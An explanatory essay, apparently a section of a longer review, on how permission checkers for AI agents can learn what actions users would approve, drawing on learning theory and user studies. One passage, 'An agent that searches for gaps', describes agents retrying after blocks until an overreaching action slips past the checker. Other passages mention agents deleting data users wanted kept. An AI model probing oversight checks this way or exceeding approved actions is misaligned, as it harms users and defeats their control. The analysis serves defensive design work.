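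The reply there is that the examples may be ambiguous in ways the designers don't know about, so the learner can't tell which category they meant. In the number example, "all odd numbers" wrongly accepts none of the seven labelled numbers, so multiplying the penalty for false acceptances by 100 has no effect. The penalty for complexity then favours the broadest rule. Similarly, "delete anything" makes no errors on a record that holds only approvals.

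The objection is stronger if the penalty applies to the errors a learner expects as well as those it has seen. Suppose the eight rules that fit the two approvals are equally probable, and a false acceptance is penalized 100 times as heavily as a false block. The checker should then allow an action only if the chance that the user would refuse it is below 1 in 101. At least four of the eight rules forbid each disputed kind of branch, so the chance of refusal is at least 50%. The checker therefore allows only the two kinds that all eight rules allow, which is the conservative boundary. A heavy penalty can produce this boundary, but only in a learner that keeps track of the other rules the user might have had in mind.

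### Declining to decide

A checker can keep all the surviving rules instead of choosing one. As with the two readings of the branch request, it can decide where they all agree and abstain elsewhere, which for an agent usually means asking the user. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes this as the extreme case in which a wrong decision carries an infinite penalty and an abstention only a finite one. *Knows What It Knows*, by Li, Littman and Walsh, introduced the framework, known as KWIK, for settings where the learner's actions affect which examples it sees, as an agent's do.

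The disagreement region, by its standard definition, is the set of cases on which at least two of the rules under consideration differ (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023, *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*). The last column of the table counts the kinds of branch in this region.

If one of the rules on the list is right, a learner that decides only outside this region never makes a mistake. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) shows that such a learner abstains at most |H| − 1 times for a list of |H| rules. It abstains only when some rules disagree, so each answer eliminates at least one of them. No method that avoids all mistakes can decide more cases, according to a result by El-Yaniv and Wiener that *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) builds on. If all 16 kinds of branch were equally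 common, the checker would decide 62.5% of cases after the informative refusal and 25% after the uninformative one.

With 16 possible rules, the agent may need as many as 15 questions. This happens if the user requires all four attributes and the agent happens to start with the branches that have the fewest, because each refusal then eliminates only one rule. With 20 attributes, the same order would take 1,048,575 questions. An agent that could choose which branches to ask about would need only one question per attribute, but Arbital's *Reliable prediction* warns that software that picks its own questions may ask people about "weird" cases.

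"Never makes a mistake" also holds only if the right rule is among the candidates. Suppose the user would let the agent delete any of their own local branches that is either merged or stale. A rule that only lists required attributes cannot express "either". The user approves deleting one branch that is merged but not stale and another that is stale but not merged. Any rule that fits both approvals must ignore both attributes. Four such rules remain, and all four allow the agent to delete the unmerged branch that the user was working on this morning. The checker would find no disagreement among them and would allow the deletion without asking the user.

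A user's mistake does similar damage. If they click "deny" on a branch they would normally approve, a strict learner permanently discards the correct rule.

### How many answers are enough

A checker needs fewer examples if we accept a small error rate instead of demanding certainty. Suppose the right rule is on a list of |H| rules, and each example is a random draw from the same mix of cases the checker will face later. A rule that errs on more than a share ε of that mix fits one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, and fits n of them with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−εn). There are at most |H| such bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H|e^(−εn). To bring that chance down to δ, it is enough to have

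n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε

The table gives the number of examples for 95% confidence, which means δ = 0.05.

| Rules considered | Number of rules | Examples for 5% error | Examples for 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required attributes, out of 4 | 16 | 116 | 577 |
| Any boundary on 4 attributes | 65,536 | 282 | 1,409 |
| Required attributes, out of 20 | about 1 million | 338 | 1,686 |
| Any boundary on 20 attributes | 2 to the power of about 1 million | about 14.5 million | about 73 million |

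The number of examples grows with the logarithm of the number of rules, so a list 65,536 times as long needs only about three times as many examples. The 282 random examples in the second row are enough, even though labels on some kinds of branch give no information about the others, because they will include nearly all the common kinds and the guarantee tolerates errors on rare ones. With 20 attributes there are over a million kinds, far too many to memorise.

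These numbers of examples are enough even in the worst case, and fewer may be enough if the user's answers happen to be informative. But with only ten random examples, even the list of 16 rules has a guarantee only that the error is at most 58%. If none of the 16 rules fits the user's answers perfectly, the standard bound rises to about 1,300 examples for measuring every rule's error rate to within five percentage points.

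Most real records also consist largely of approvals. For example, users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts before auto mode. If someone would refuse 3% of an agent's actions, the chance that they would approve 100 in a row is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A run of 100 approvals is therefore still compatible with a refusal rate of up to about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent that takes 200 actions a day would overreach about six times a day. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% would take roughly 3,000 approvals in a row.

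### Blocked actions teach nothing

The sample bound assumes that every example is correctly labeled. When a checker blocks an action outright, that action gets no label, because nobody finds out whether the user would have approved it.

Learning theorists call this the apple tasting problem. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) traces it to work by Helmbold and colleagues in 1992, who imagined a packaging plant worker learning to recognise bad apples by sight. The worker can check a guess only by tasting the apple, so never finds out whether the discarded apples were good. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, give the example of a spam filter, whose users rarely look through the mail it hides. A permission checker that wrongly blocks a whole class of harmless actions can likewise go on doing so indefinitely, with no evidence of the mistake in its record.

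The effect depends on how many kinds of action the user approves. Suppose there are unlimited kinds, and the checker gets an answer only after actions it allows. If the user approves all kinds but one, a checker that allows everything makes one mistake and learns the exception. If the user refuses all but one, a checker that blocks everything learns nothing. Raman and colleagues show that the expected number of mistakes with this second user grows with √T, where T is the number of decisions. A bound from Helmbold and colleagues limits this number to 200 in 10,000 decisions. If the checker got an answer after every decision, it would make at most one mistake with either user.

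An agent usually chooses what to propose, but that doesn't remove the difficulty. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, let the learner choose the order in which it takes the cases. They prove that the number of mistakes must then follow one of four patterns: it stays constant, grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of cases, grows roughly with the square root of that number, or grows in proportion to it. The user who approves only one kind of action still falls in the square-root group.

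This theory's solution is to taste an apple now and then even when it looks bad. That is reasonable for apples, but a checker can't let an agent force-push to a colleague's branch to find out whether anyone minds. The theory also treats wrongly discarding an apple and wrongly tasting one as equal mistakes, whereas a security boundary exists because wrongly allowing an action is worse than wrongly blocking it. Asking the user gets the label without taking the action, but it interrupts them. Even allowed actions don't always produce labels. Emily found out which messages her agent had deleted only because she went and looked.

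### New actions and old examples

Summer Yue's agent worked well for weeks on a small inbox before it failed on her real one. The sample bound does not cover a change like that, because it applies only while new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones.

Suppose a user approves payments up to a limit they have never stated. If the amounts arrive at random from a fixed mix, the gap between the largest approved payment and the smallest refused one shrinks quickly, and few new payments fall inside it. If an adversary picks each amount to land in the gap, the checker can be wrong every time, indefinitely. Goel and colleagues use rules of this type to show how much the two situations differ. They propose a setting in between, in which cases come from a fixed mix but an adversary can insert any number of others. The checker may abstain on the inserted cases without penalty, but it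 doesn't know which they are. If it knows the mix in advance, its total errors grow only with the logarithm of the number of cases.

*Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) does not require that knowledge and also allows answers that no rule fits perfectly. The algorithm keeps a collection of boundary pairs, each with a narrow boundary inside a wide one. Each pair accepts whatever lies inside the narrow boundary, rejects whatever lies outside the wide one, and abstains in between. For each case, the algorithm picks a pair at random according to its weight, then lowers the weight of every pair that decided wrongly. Montasser proves similar guarantees for a version in which the learner sees no label when it abstains.

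Montasser cites proofs that, for some very simple sets of rules, over T actions any learner that doesn't know the mix must either make on the order of √T wrong decisions or abstain needlessly on the order of √T ordinary cases. Over 10,000 actions, that is 100 wrong decisions or 100 needless abstentions, give or take a constant factor. If every case may come from an adversary, even a learner that can abstain cannot learn a rule as simple as "anything between these two values".

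### An agent that searches for gaps

An agent doesn't choose its actions at random either, because it looks for whatever gets the task done and tries another method if the checker blocks one. Suppose a checker misses 5% of overreaching actions, and each new attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through. After 20 attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 64%. Auto mode's limit of three blocks in a row would keep that chance to 14%. Real attempts aren't independent, and many retries are safer methods that the user would welcome. But the miss rate on a fixed test set can still understate the risk, because an agent can keep trying after a block.

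This can happen without the agent intending it. If the most convenient methods include some that the user would refuse, the checker stops the ones it recognises, so the methods that get through are disproportionately ones it misjudged. Yudkowsky discusses an extreme version, in which someone trains a powerful AI on pictures of smiling faces to show it what to bring about. The AI fills the world with microscopic smiley faces, which fit the simple category it learned better than people do.

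A narrower boundary leaves fewer mistakes for an optimiser to find, but Yudkowsky warns that strong enough optimisation might also find a loophole in the definition of "conservative". One suggestion is for the system to flag any step unlike those people have previously approved and show it to the user first, but this brings back the ordinary weaknesses of user review.

### Learning from what people pass up

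An agent can get examples from a user's own work without prompting the user. Suppose it watches the user tidy a repository by hand. Deleting all 40 old branches would be the quickest way to clear the clutter, but the user deletes 12 and leaves the rest. The agent might infer that something rules out deleting the other 28.

Roboticists have turned this idea into a method called inverse constraint learning. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) contrasts it with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward, a score for how good each outcome is, from an expert's behavior. Inverse constraint learning takes the reward as known and infers the limits the expert stayed within while pursuing it.

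Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, start from the example of a friend who makes toast in your kitchen without breaking your plates, although you never mentioned plates. Their algorithm repeatedly finds the behaviour that earns the most reward under its current guess at the constraint, then revises the guess to penalise that behaviour as much as possible relative to what the expert demonstrated. Over many rounds, it comes to forbid high-reward behaviour that the expert could have chosen but didn't.

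Experts leave most things undone for no particular reason, but Kim and colleagues note that earlier methods often forbade everything the expert hadn't done. If two constraints differ only in situations the expert never entered, no demonstration can distinguish them. Kim and colleagues get better results by combining tasks that share a constraint, such as making toast and washing dishes, because each task takes the expert into different situations. Recovering the constraint exactly would take much more evidence. One condition that they prove sufficient requires as many distinct expert policies as there are pairs of situation and action, so 100 situations with four actions each would require 400 policies. They consider exact recovery the wrong goal for realistic problems and aim for behaviour about as safe as the expert's.

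More recent work makes better use of safe examples. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, learn how a robot moves, then generate variations on the demonstrations that would have earned more reward. They treat these as probable violations, because a near-optimal demonstrator would otherwise have chosen them. Very few demonstrations can be enough in a structured setting. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) reports that the error in the constraints inferred for a pair of mobile robot arms fell from 0.190 after one demonstration to 0.009 after eight, where 0 means every constraint is right.

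These methods rely on knowing the demonstrator's goal and on the demonstrator pursuing it well. Zhang, Chou and Chiu assume a known reward in their main setting. A person tidying branches satisfies neither condition very well, since they may have stopped after 12 for an unrelated reason, such as lunch. People also want different things. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) try to separate the limits that a group of demonstrators share from their individual preferences in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*. A similar method might let an agent learn from many users that colleagues' work is off-limits, and learn from each user how tidy they like their own.

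### Why behaviour alone does not fix preferences

The lunch example is one case of a general problem. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward R, which is what they want, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all their biases and lapses. An observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R). They prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

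The proof is to pair any reward with a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. A user who clicks "approve" on every prompt without reading it behaves like this planner. That user's record is identical to the record of someone who reads each prompt and is happy with every action.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when theories fit the same data, doesn't reveal what a person wants. "They act this way whatever they want" and "they want exactly what they do" are among the simplest explanations available, while an account of the person's real wants and biases is probably much longer. Any explanation (p, R) also has a mirror image, (−p, −R), that is about as simple, in which the person wants the opposite and pursues it as badly as possible. More observation can't settle the matter, because the result already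 assumes that the observer can predict everything the person will do.

They illustrate the opposite case with a poker hand. Alice has a full house and calls a bet from Bob, who has been playing very confidently. She may want the money and think Bob is unlikely to hold the one hand that beats hers. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confidence that he will. The call is consistent with both explanations, even though her reward in one is exactly the negative of her reward in the other.

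An observer who infers the wrong reward function can do a lot of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the observer adopts, its shortfall under some possible reward function is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people work out what others want all the time. They conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others tend to want and what counts as a mistake. These assumptions can't come from observed behaviour alone.

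The theorem matters more for permission checking when the boundary is defined as what the user would approve with full information. The checker must then work out which past answers were careless or mistaken, and it cannot learn that from any number of answers. If the boundary is instead whatever the user would answer when asked, the checker only has to predict answers, and the theorem doesn't prevent it from doing that well. But a checker trained on the clicks of someone who approves everything will learn to approve everything, so it will predict that person's next click almost perfectly and give them no protection.

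### Assumptions that make inference possible

Designers can overcome each of these obstacles by making an assumption. The labels don't supply these assumptions, but designers can choose ones that are likely to hold. They can describe actions by a few attributes that matter to most people, so that the list of candidate rules is short and probably includes a good one. They can treat an answer as sincere if the user read a clear description and hadn't already answered dozens of prompts that day. They can apply what a checker has learned only to actions like those in the record, and send the rest to the user.

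A language model can also help choose between rules, because its training text includes many people explaining what they want and complaining about what went wrong. After the uninformative refusal, seven rules fit the record equally well. A model trained on developers' complaints about lost work should give "own and merged" more weight than "any local branch", and it might suggest attributes nobody had listed.

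Statisticians call such a starting weight a prior. A standard version of the sample bound shows how much it can save. If the prior gives the correct rule a probability P before the user has answered anything, the bound becomes

n ≥ (ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ))/ε

With no preference among the 65,536 boundaries, P is 1/65,536, and the bound is 282 examples for 5% error at 95% confidence, as before. If the model assigns the right boundary a probability of one half, 74 examples are enough. If it assigns a probability of one in a billion, the number rises to 475. Even with a probability of 1, the bound is 60, the number of random examples needed to confirm any single rule to this standard. Prior knowledge therefore helps much more with proposing a boundary than with confirming that a particular user has it.

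The prior doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because writing is also behaviour. Someone still has to decide that people who write "I was furious when it deleted my branch" mostly mean it. That normative assumption is very safe, and the model probably picks up many similar ones from how people discuss each other's wishes and mistakes.

A prior of this kind reflects what people usually want, so its guesses will be worse for a user who keeps merged branches as a record of past work. That user will need to refuse more actions to correct the checker. Yang and colleagues' results also suggest that models don't reliably apply even a common expectation, such as leaving colleagues' files alone, unless someone states it. Measuring how well models predict particular people's decisions requires records of what those people allowed and refused.

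## Predicting real users' decisions from their past ones

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people what an assistant could do with their personal data, then tried to predict each person's answers from their other answers. Researchers had attempted something similar for smartphone app permissions, such as access to the camera or the user's location. Wu and colleagues cite a "personalized privacy assistant" from 2016 that handled these permissions, and later work on household devices and voice assistants. Those systems handled a short list of known resources, and notable studies of voice assistants covered only 15 types of data. Agents keep encountering new types, and Wu and colleagues used 142 in their study alone.

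Participants trained an imaginary assistant on a website built for the study. In each of 20 questions, the assistant received a request, such as retrieving last year's tax filing, and asked to share particular data with a particular tool. For each piece of data, participants could choose to always share it, share it this time but be asked again, withhold it this time but be asked again, or never share it. Five of the questions included data that the task didn't need, and every question included a warning that the assistant might ask for too much.

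The predictor combined a language model with collaborative filtering, a method shops use to recommend products. The language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, received the user's age range, education, gender, attitudes to AI and privacy, and past decisions. Collaborative filtering finds people whose past answers resemble the user's and predicts that the user will answer as they did. Unlike the language model, it can't handle a type of data that nobody has made a decision about. Wu and colleagues added the most confident 35% of the collaborative filtering predictions to the language model's prompt. Accuracy fell when they added all of them.

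### What a short history adds

Wu and colleagues tested the predictor on questions held back from each person's history. They counted a grant as a "positive", so their false-positive rate is a miss rate, the share of refusals that the predictor would have overridden. Their false-negative rate is a false-block rate, the share of grants that the predictor would have refused.

| Predictor and history | Accuracy | Miss rate | False-block rate |
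|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | 69.3% | 100% | 0% |
| No history | 66.9% | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| 1–4 queries | 77.7% | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| 2–8 queries | about 82% | 21.2% | 16.4% |
| 3–12 queries | about 84% | 18.7% | 15.3% |
| 4–16 queries (full history) | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

The top row is software that always allows sharing, which needs no model. It would be right 69.3% of the time, because 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the test were grants. That is more often than the predictor with no history, but it would override every refusal, while the predictor caught about 69% of them. Accuracy alone therefore makes the predictor look worse than it is.

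The biggest gain came from the first one to four queries. A few answers are not enough to determine a user's rule, so much of this gain probably comes from the language model's existing assumptions about people. The histories also contain more decisions than queries, because one query can involve several types of data. Participants in the test averaged 42 usable decisions from at most 20 queries, so four queries would typically supply at least eight decisions.

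With full history, the predictor would still have shared data in about 350 of the 2,319 cases where the user had refused, a miss rate of 15.2%. These errors made up about 7% of its grants, but that share depends on how often people refuse. If an agent proposed more things its user would refuse, a larger share of its automatic approvals would be wrong even if the miss rate stayed the same.

Wu and colleagues raised accuracy to 94.4% by using the predictor only for the 25.9% of decisions where it was most confident and leaving the rest to the user. Collaborative filtering alone did slightly better under a similar restriction, with 95.8% accuracy on 27.3% of decisions. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 69.3% accuracy of always allowing, because users may have allowed a different share of the cases where the predictors were most confident.

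### What counted as a decision

Wu and colleagues used only "always" and "never" answers as labels. For data the task needed, participants chose "always" 33.8% of the time on average and "never" 10.7%, so more than half the time they wanted the assistant to check again. The researchers also dropped participants who gave firm answers in fewer than five scenarios. The test therefore leaves out many cases in which people were undecided, which a deployed predictor would also have to handle.

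Nine in ten participants shared data the task didn't require in at least 15.4% of the requests they saw. When they mistakenly believed a piece of data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. Wu and colleagues left answers about unnecessary data out of the prediction test, so the 85.1% doesn't measure how well the predictor would handle an agent that asks for unnecessary data.

People also became more cautious when the assistant made mistakes. The share who chose "never" at least once rose from 68.0% to 78.8% when the unnecessary data was included, and the share who chose "always" at least once fell from 82.8% to 74.4%. Decisions collected while an agent behaved well may therefore overstate what the user will accept after it makes a mistake.

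The study covered only data sharing, in imaginary scenarios. Deleting a branch or paying for a ride raises questions that sharing an address does not, such as whether the user can reverse the action. We can't infer from the 85.1% result how well users' past answers about sharing data would predict their answers about deletion.

### Where people were consistent

The predictor did best where people gave the same answer repeatedly. Around 85% of participants either allowed all entertainment requests or refused them all, and a similar share did so for smart-home requests. In shopping, finance and travel, only 32% to 44% did. Some of the variation within a domain came from the sensitivity of the data. When planning travel, participants chose "always" for 43.9% of requests involving the calendar but only 17.8% of those involving cloud storage, which held passport scans and visa records.

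People agreed closely about some types of data and hardly at all about others. The standard deviation of their answers was 0.125 for music listening history and 0.498 for account credentials. If a grant counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, about 98% of people gave the same answer about music history, while answers about credentials were split almost evenly. Other users' answers are therefore a good guide to what a person will decide about music history, but nearly useless for credentials.

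This variation also affected the predictor's errors. It was right every time about fitness goals and hobbies, but only 59.1% of the time about payment details, where it refused 87.5% of the requests that users would have granted. Its miss rate was highest for social requests, at 23.3%.

The predictor's accuracy also varied widely between users. It made no mistakes for 12.7% of people, and for 37.2% it never shared anything they had refused. But for the fifth of users it predicted worst, its average accuracy was 69.7%. One person was happy to share data about travel, health and the home but usually refused in finance, shopping and social life. The predictor was right about that person 49.0% of the time, apparently because it applied the person's habits in one group of domains to the other. The users it predicted best had somewhat longer histories, averaging 11.7 queries against 9.4 for those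 it predicted worst.

In Yan's study of a simulated day, participants judged two example actions in each of four categories before the day began: spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Among those who then wrote standing rules, the two answers differed in 66 of 140 cases, and in those cases a rule based on either example alone would have got the other one wrong.

Even a participant's earlier answer about the same action didn't always predict their later decision. On 56 occasions, a participant said "never" to an action that went beyond the task, then chose "ask" for its whole category and was asked about that action during the day. Participants approved the action on 24 of those occasions. We can't tell whether they had changed their minds or paid less attention the second time. A system that had learned "never" from the earlier answers would have blocked those 24 actions,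 while one that had learned from the later approvals would have allowed them next time.

### Learning from what the agent has already done

Answering 20 questions takes effort, so some systems learn from ordinary use instead. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) logs an agent's work during a trial period, then turns the logs into rules for each tool. It generalises from the inputs it has seen, because listing every permitted value would be impractical. It might permit any address at the company after seeing emails to several colleagues, or let a travel agent's search tool accept any city.

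AgentGuardian also learns which tools may follow one another. It draws a graph with an arrow from tool A to tool B if B directly followed A in at least one logged run, and it treats any transition without an arrow as a violation. This can stop an agent from exporting a file and then emailing it, even if each tool is permitted separately. But each arrow covers only two consecutive steps. Suppose one run exported records, compressed them and saved them to disk, while another opened a brochure, compressed it and emailed it. As the paper defines the graph, it would then allow an agent to export records, compress them and email them, although no logged run did this.

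The more serious limitation is that the logs record what the agent did without showing whether anyone approved it. Abaev and colleagues assume that no misuse occurs during the trial, and suggest excluding rare inputs or having staff review them. That may remove a single odd email address, but it won't remove unwanted behavior that the agent repeats often. If Emily's agent had deleted promotions every day of the trial, the deletions would have been among the most common entries in the log.

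*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from both successes and failures after each task. It stores them in five places, including example-based memories and a permission policy that defines which risky actions need authorization. It also retrains a small model that judges whether individual steps are safe. On a stream of 1,024 test tasks, 28.4% ended in an unsafe outcome when the system stayed fixed, 18.0% when it stored lessons, and 14.0% when it also retrained the model. The completion rate rose from 43.8% to 76.1%, so the system did not become safer just by refusing more.

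The improvement carried over to 300 tasks that SafeCoEvo hadn't learned from, of which 7.7% ended unsafely, compared with 24% to 29% under three rival systems. However, the feedback came from the benchmarks' scoring, and a user rarely supplies a reliable verdict after every task. Cheng and colleagues also strip out task details so that each lesson applies more widely. This is sensible for a lesson such as "don't follow instructions found in a file", which holds for everyone, but less suitable for learning that one user keeps old branches as a record.

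### How far one approval should reach

A system that learns from a user's decisions has to determine how broadly each one applies. Michael and Roesner found two proposed systems that turn a single choice to allow or deny an action into a policy for future actions, which the user cannot prevent or reverse. *Janus*, by Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), is a test bed for comparing six permission assistants, one of which turns a single decision into a broader rule. According to Yan's summary of the tests, which used simulated users, a rule that suited one case did not necessarily suit a later one. Brigham and colleagues found that no assistant was best in all three scenarios, and that users' input could strengthen security considerably.

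Conleash leaves the choice to the user. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, describe each tool call by four properties:

φ = ⟨l_i, l_o, τ, E⟩

Here l_i is where the input comes from, l_o is where the output goes, τ is how sensitive the data is, and E is the set of effects, such as reading or deleting. An earlier approval φ′ covers a new call φ only if φ ⊑ φ′, meaning the new call stays within the approved limits on every property.

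Suppose an agent wants to search a sales folder for prices. Conleash offers the user several versions of "always allow", such as one for the current file and one for the folder that contains it. If the user picks the folder, later searches there run without a prompt. Conleash asks again if the agent tries to search the user's home directory, which is outside the approved input, or delete a file in the sales folder, which is outside the approved effects. Users can also set bans that no later approval overrides. Conleash follows sensitive data through several steps, so compressing a private file doesn't make it acceptable to email.

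On 984 test traces, Conleash let through 0.6% of the calls that exceeded an earlier approval, and it interrupted or blocked 1.7% of harmless ones. In 50 real agent sessions, it missed 13 of 291 boundary crossings, or 4.5%. These error rates are low, but they are for a narrower task than Wu and colleagues' 15.2%. Conleash checks whether an action is inside a boundary the user has picked, while Wu and colleagues' system predicts where the boundary is. If the user picks a folder that contains a file they would rather keep private, Conleash can work perfectly and still let the agent read it.

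Like other structured rules, the four properties leave out some facts that matter to users, such as whether a branch's work has been merged. A standing approval for deleting local branches could therefore cover deleting a branch with unmerged work.

In a study with 16 people, participants granted these limited standing permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted unlimited ones with an ordinary "always allow" button, and 15 preferred Conleash. This suggests people will decide in advance if the options are narrow enough. Yan's participants, who had only four broad categories, mostly chose "ask". However, more standing permissions are an improvement only if the limits are right, and a preference survey doesn't test that.

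What people want also changes over time. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes Hedwig, a system that learns guidelines from developers' decisions and comments and uses them to adjust when a coding agent should ask for input. A developer may want closer oversight of one task than another, or less oversight as time goes on, and Hedwig allows for both.

### The rules users write for themselves

When users write their own rules, many generalise much further than a cautious learner would. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. It also reported that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for an interpreter, such as one that allows any command beginning with "python".

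An interpreter rule, such as one that allows any Python command, looks specific but is almost as broad as allowing everything, because a Python program can delete files, send data over the internet or start other programs. A developer who has approved the same test script 20 times may write this rule to stop the approval prompts. The rule fits all 20 approvals, but it also allows a one-line program that erases the project.

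Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that permits nearly anything. If they are shares of rule-writers, about 24% of all users had such a rule. Either way, writing such a broad rule is a common mistake, and Anthropic said the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% of users had either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

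The figures don't show that these users wanted the agent to have so much freedom. Some may have worked in a disposable environment where the agent could do little damage. Others may have chosen the broad rule because a rule for one exact command stops matching once the agent adds an option or renames a file. Auto mode ignores these broad rules while it is on, so Anthropic evidently does not treat them as reliable statements of what users would approve.

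### Proposing a rule from repeated approvals

Yan suggests that software could detect a pattern in a user's decisions and propose a narrow rule for them to confirm. For example, after a user repeatedly approves messages to one person, the software could offer to allow messages to that person while still requiring approval for new recipients. This avoids both a predictor's guesses and the overly broad rules people write by hand.

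Suppose Emily has approved 12 emails from her agent to her accountant, each with an invoice attached. A reasonable procedure would run as follows:

1. **Group similar approvals.** The software collects past actions with the same effect, destination and kind of data. It leaves out answers that Emily seems to have given by habit, since those say little about what she wants.
2. **Look for refusals nearby.** If Emily once refused to send her accountant a bank statement, the rule must exclude bank statements. If she has refused something that no simple rule can separate from the approvals, the software should go on asking.
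3. **Draft the narrowest useful rule.** Here it would allow emails to that one address with attachments from the invoices folder. "Any file to the accountant" and "invoices to anyone" also fit all 12 approvals, but nothing in the record supports the extra freedom.
4. **Test the edges with examples.** The software shows Emily some actions the rule would allow and some it would not, such as an invoice from a client she hasn't dealt with before. It is best to change one detail at a time, so that a "no" has only one possible cause.
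5. **Get her confirmation.** Emily can accept the rule, narrow it or decline it. The software then gives it an expiry date and keeps a log of every action it permits. Any absolute ban she has set still applies.

Step 5 matters because a short run of approvals proves very little. At 95% confidence, 12 approvals in a row are compatible with a refusal rate as high as about 22%, and 30 in a row with a rate as high as about 10%. Most of the protection has to come from keeping the rule narrow and from Emily knowing what she has agreed to.

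The software should also be slower to propose rules for some kinds of data. Wu and colleagues found that people split almost evenly over account credentials and driving licence numbers, and suggest excluding such types from automatic prediction. Rules for these types should depend on the user's own decisions, not on what similar people chose. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, which would be an easy way to try out a new rule.

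### Signs that a rule is too wide

A rule that is too narrow is easy to notice because the user keeps getting prompts, but a rule that is too wide removes the prompts that would have revealed the problem. Users may not sense that a rule is too wide, either. Yan's participants felt equally in control under all three permission systems, although those with standing rules blocked the least overreach. Someone therefore has to look for signs that a rule is too wide.

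| Sign | In Emily's case |
|---|---|
| The rule allows something the user has refused | It permits the bank statement she once declined to send |
| The user undoes or complains about an action it allowed | She asks the accountant to delete an attachment |
| The log shows kinds of action that were not among the approvals | The agent starts attaching contracts saved in the invoices folder |
| The rule allows far more than the agent has used | It covers the whole company, but every email went to one person |
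| Circumstances have changed | She has moved to a different accountant |

Software can check the first, third and fourth of these against its own records, without interrupting anyone. For the second, it needs to connect a complaint or a reversal to the rule that allowed the action. The last often leaves no trace, so it helps to give the rule an expiry date, and to occasionally show the user a few recent actions and ask whether they were all right.

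Deleting a rule that turns out to be too broad may not end the access it gave. *AC4A* (2026), which describes an access-control system for agents, notes that permissions can overlap. If an agent has one permission for October and another for the whole calendar, removing either one still leaves it with access to October. Michael and Roesner found a similar problem in Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, in mid-2026. New sessions started without the old permissions, but when a user reopened an earlier session, it could still access their files, and the app had no setting to withdraw that access. After removing a rule, the software should therefore test the unwanted action again and tell the user if anything still permits it.

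## Deciding when to ask the user, and how much the answer tells

A permission checker that can't tell whether an action is inside the approval boundary can ask the user, but every question takes up time and attention. The simplest rule weighs that cost against the loss a question might prevent. If p is the chance that the user would refuse the action, L is the loss if the agent takes it anyway, and c is the cost of interrupting, the checker should ask when

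pL > c

Suppose an agent is about to delete a branch from the server. There is a 2% chance that the user would object, and redoing the lost work would cost $500. The expected loss is $10, so a careful review is worth up to $10. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz argued in 1999 that software should use this kind of reasoning, called decision theory, to choose between acting and consulting its user (cited in Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026, *When Should AI Agents Ask?*).

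The rule assumes that a user who would object to an action will notice what is wrong with it. If the user catches only a share r of such actions, the review prevents only that share of the loss, and the rule becomes

rpL > c

In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, the same review is worth $1.36.

A quick glance also costs less than a careful review. If the user's time is worth $60 an hour, eight seconds on a prompt costs about 13 cents, so even a poor review can be worth more than it costs. A low catch rate matters more when the checker could block the action instead of asking. Suppose the chance of refusal is 20%, an interruption costs $2, and blocking an action the user wanted wastes $50 of work.

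| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Allow without asking | $100 |
| Ask a user who catches every bad action | $2 |
| Ask a user who catches 13.6% of them | $88.40 |
| Block | $40 |

A checker built on the assumption that users review carefully will ask the user here. If users review like those in Anthropic's experiment, it would be better to block the action and let the agent look for another method.

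Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a similar rule for a small model that can pass a problem to a stronger one. Leaving aside the cost of further computing, the small model should hand over when

b < q − γ/L

Here b is the chance that its own answer is right, q is the chance that the stronger model's is, and γ is the penalty for handing over. Shaikh finds that the quality of the estimate b matters more than refinements to the rule, and that confident mistakes do the most damage. The same applies to permission prompts, where a checker that puts the chance of refusal at 2% when it is really 20% may never ask the user.

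Shaikh assumes that q doesn't depend on whether the small model was right, which may not hold when the formula is applied to a human reviewer. If 98% of an agent's actions are acceptable, someone who approves everything is right 98% of the time but catches none of the bad actions. Designers therefore need to know how often a user catches bad actions, which overall accuracy can hide.

### Which questions to ask, and when

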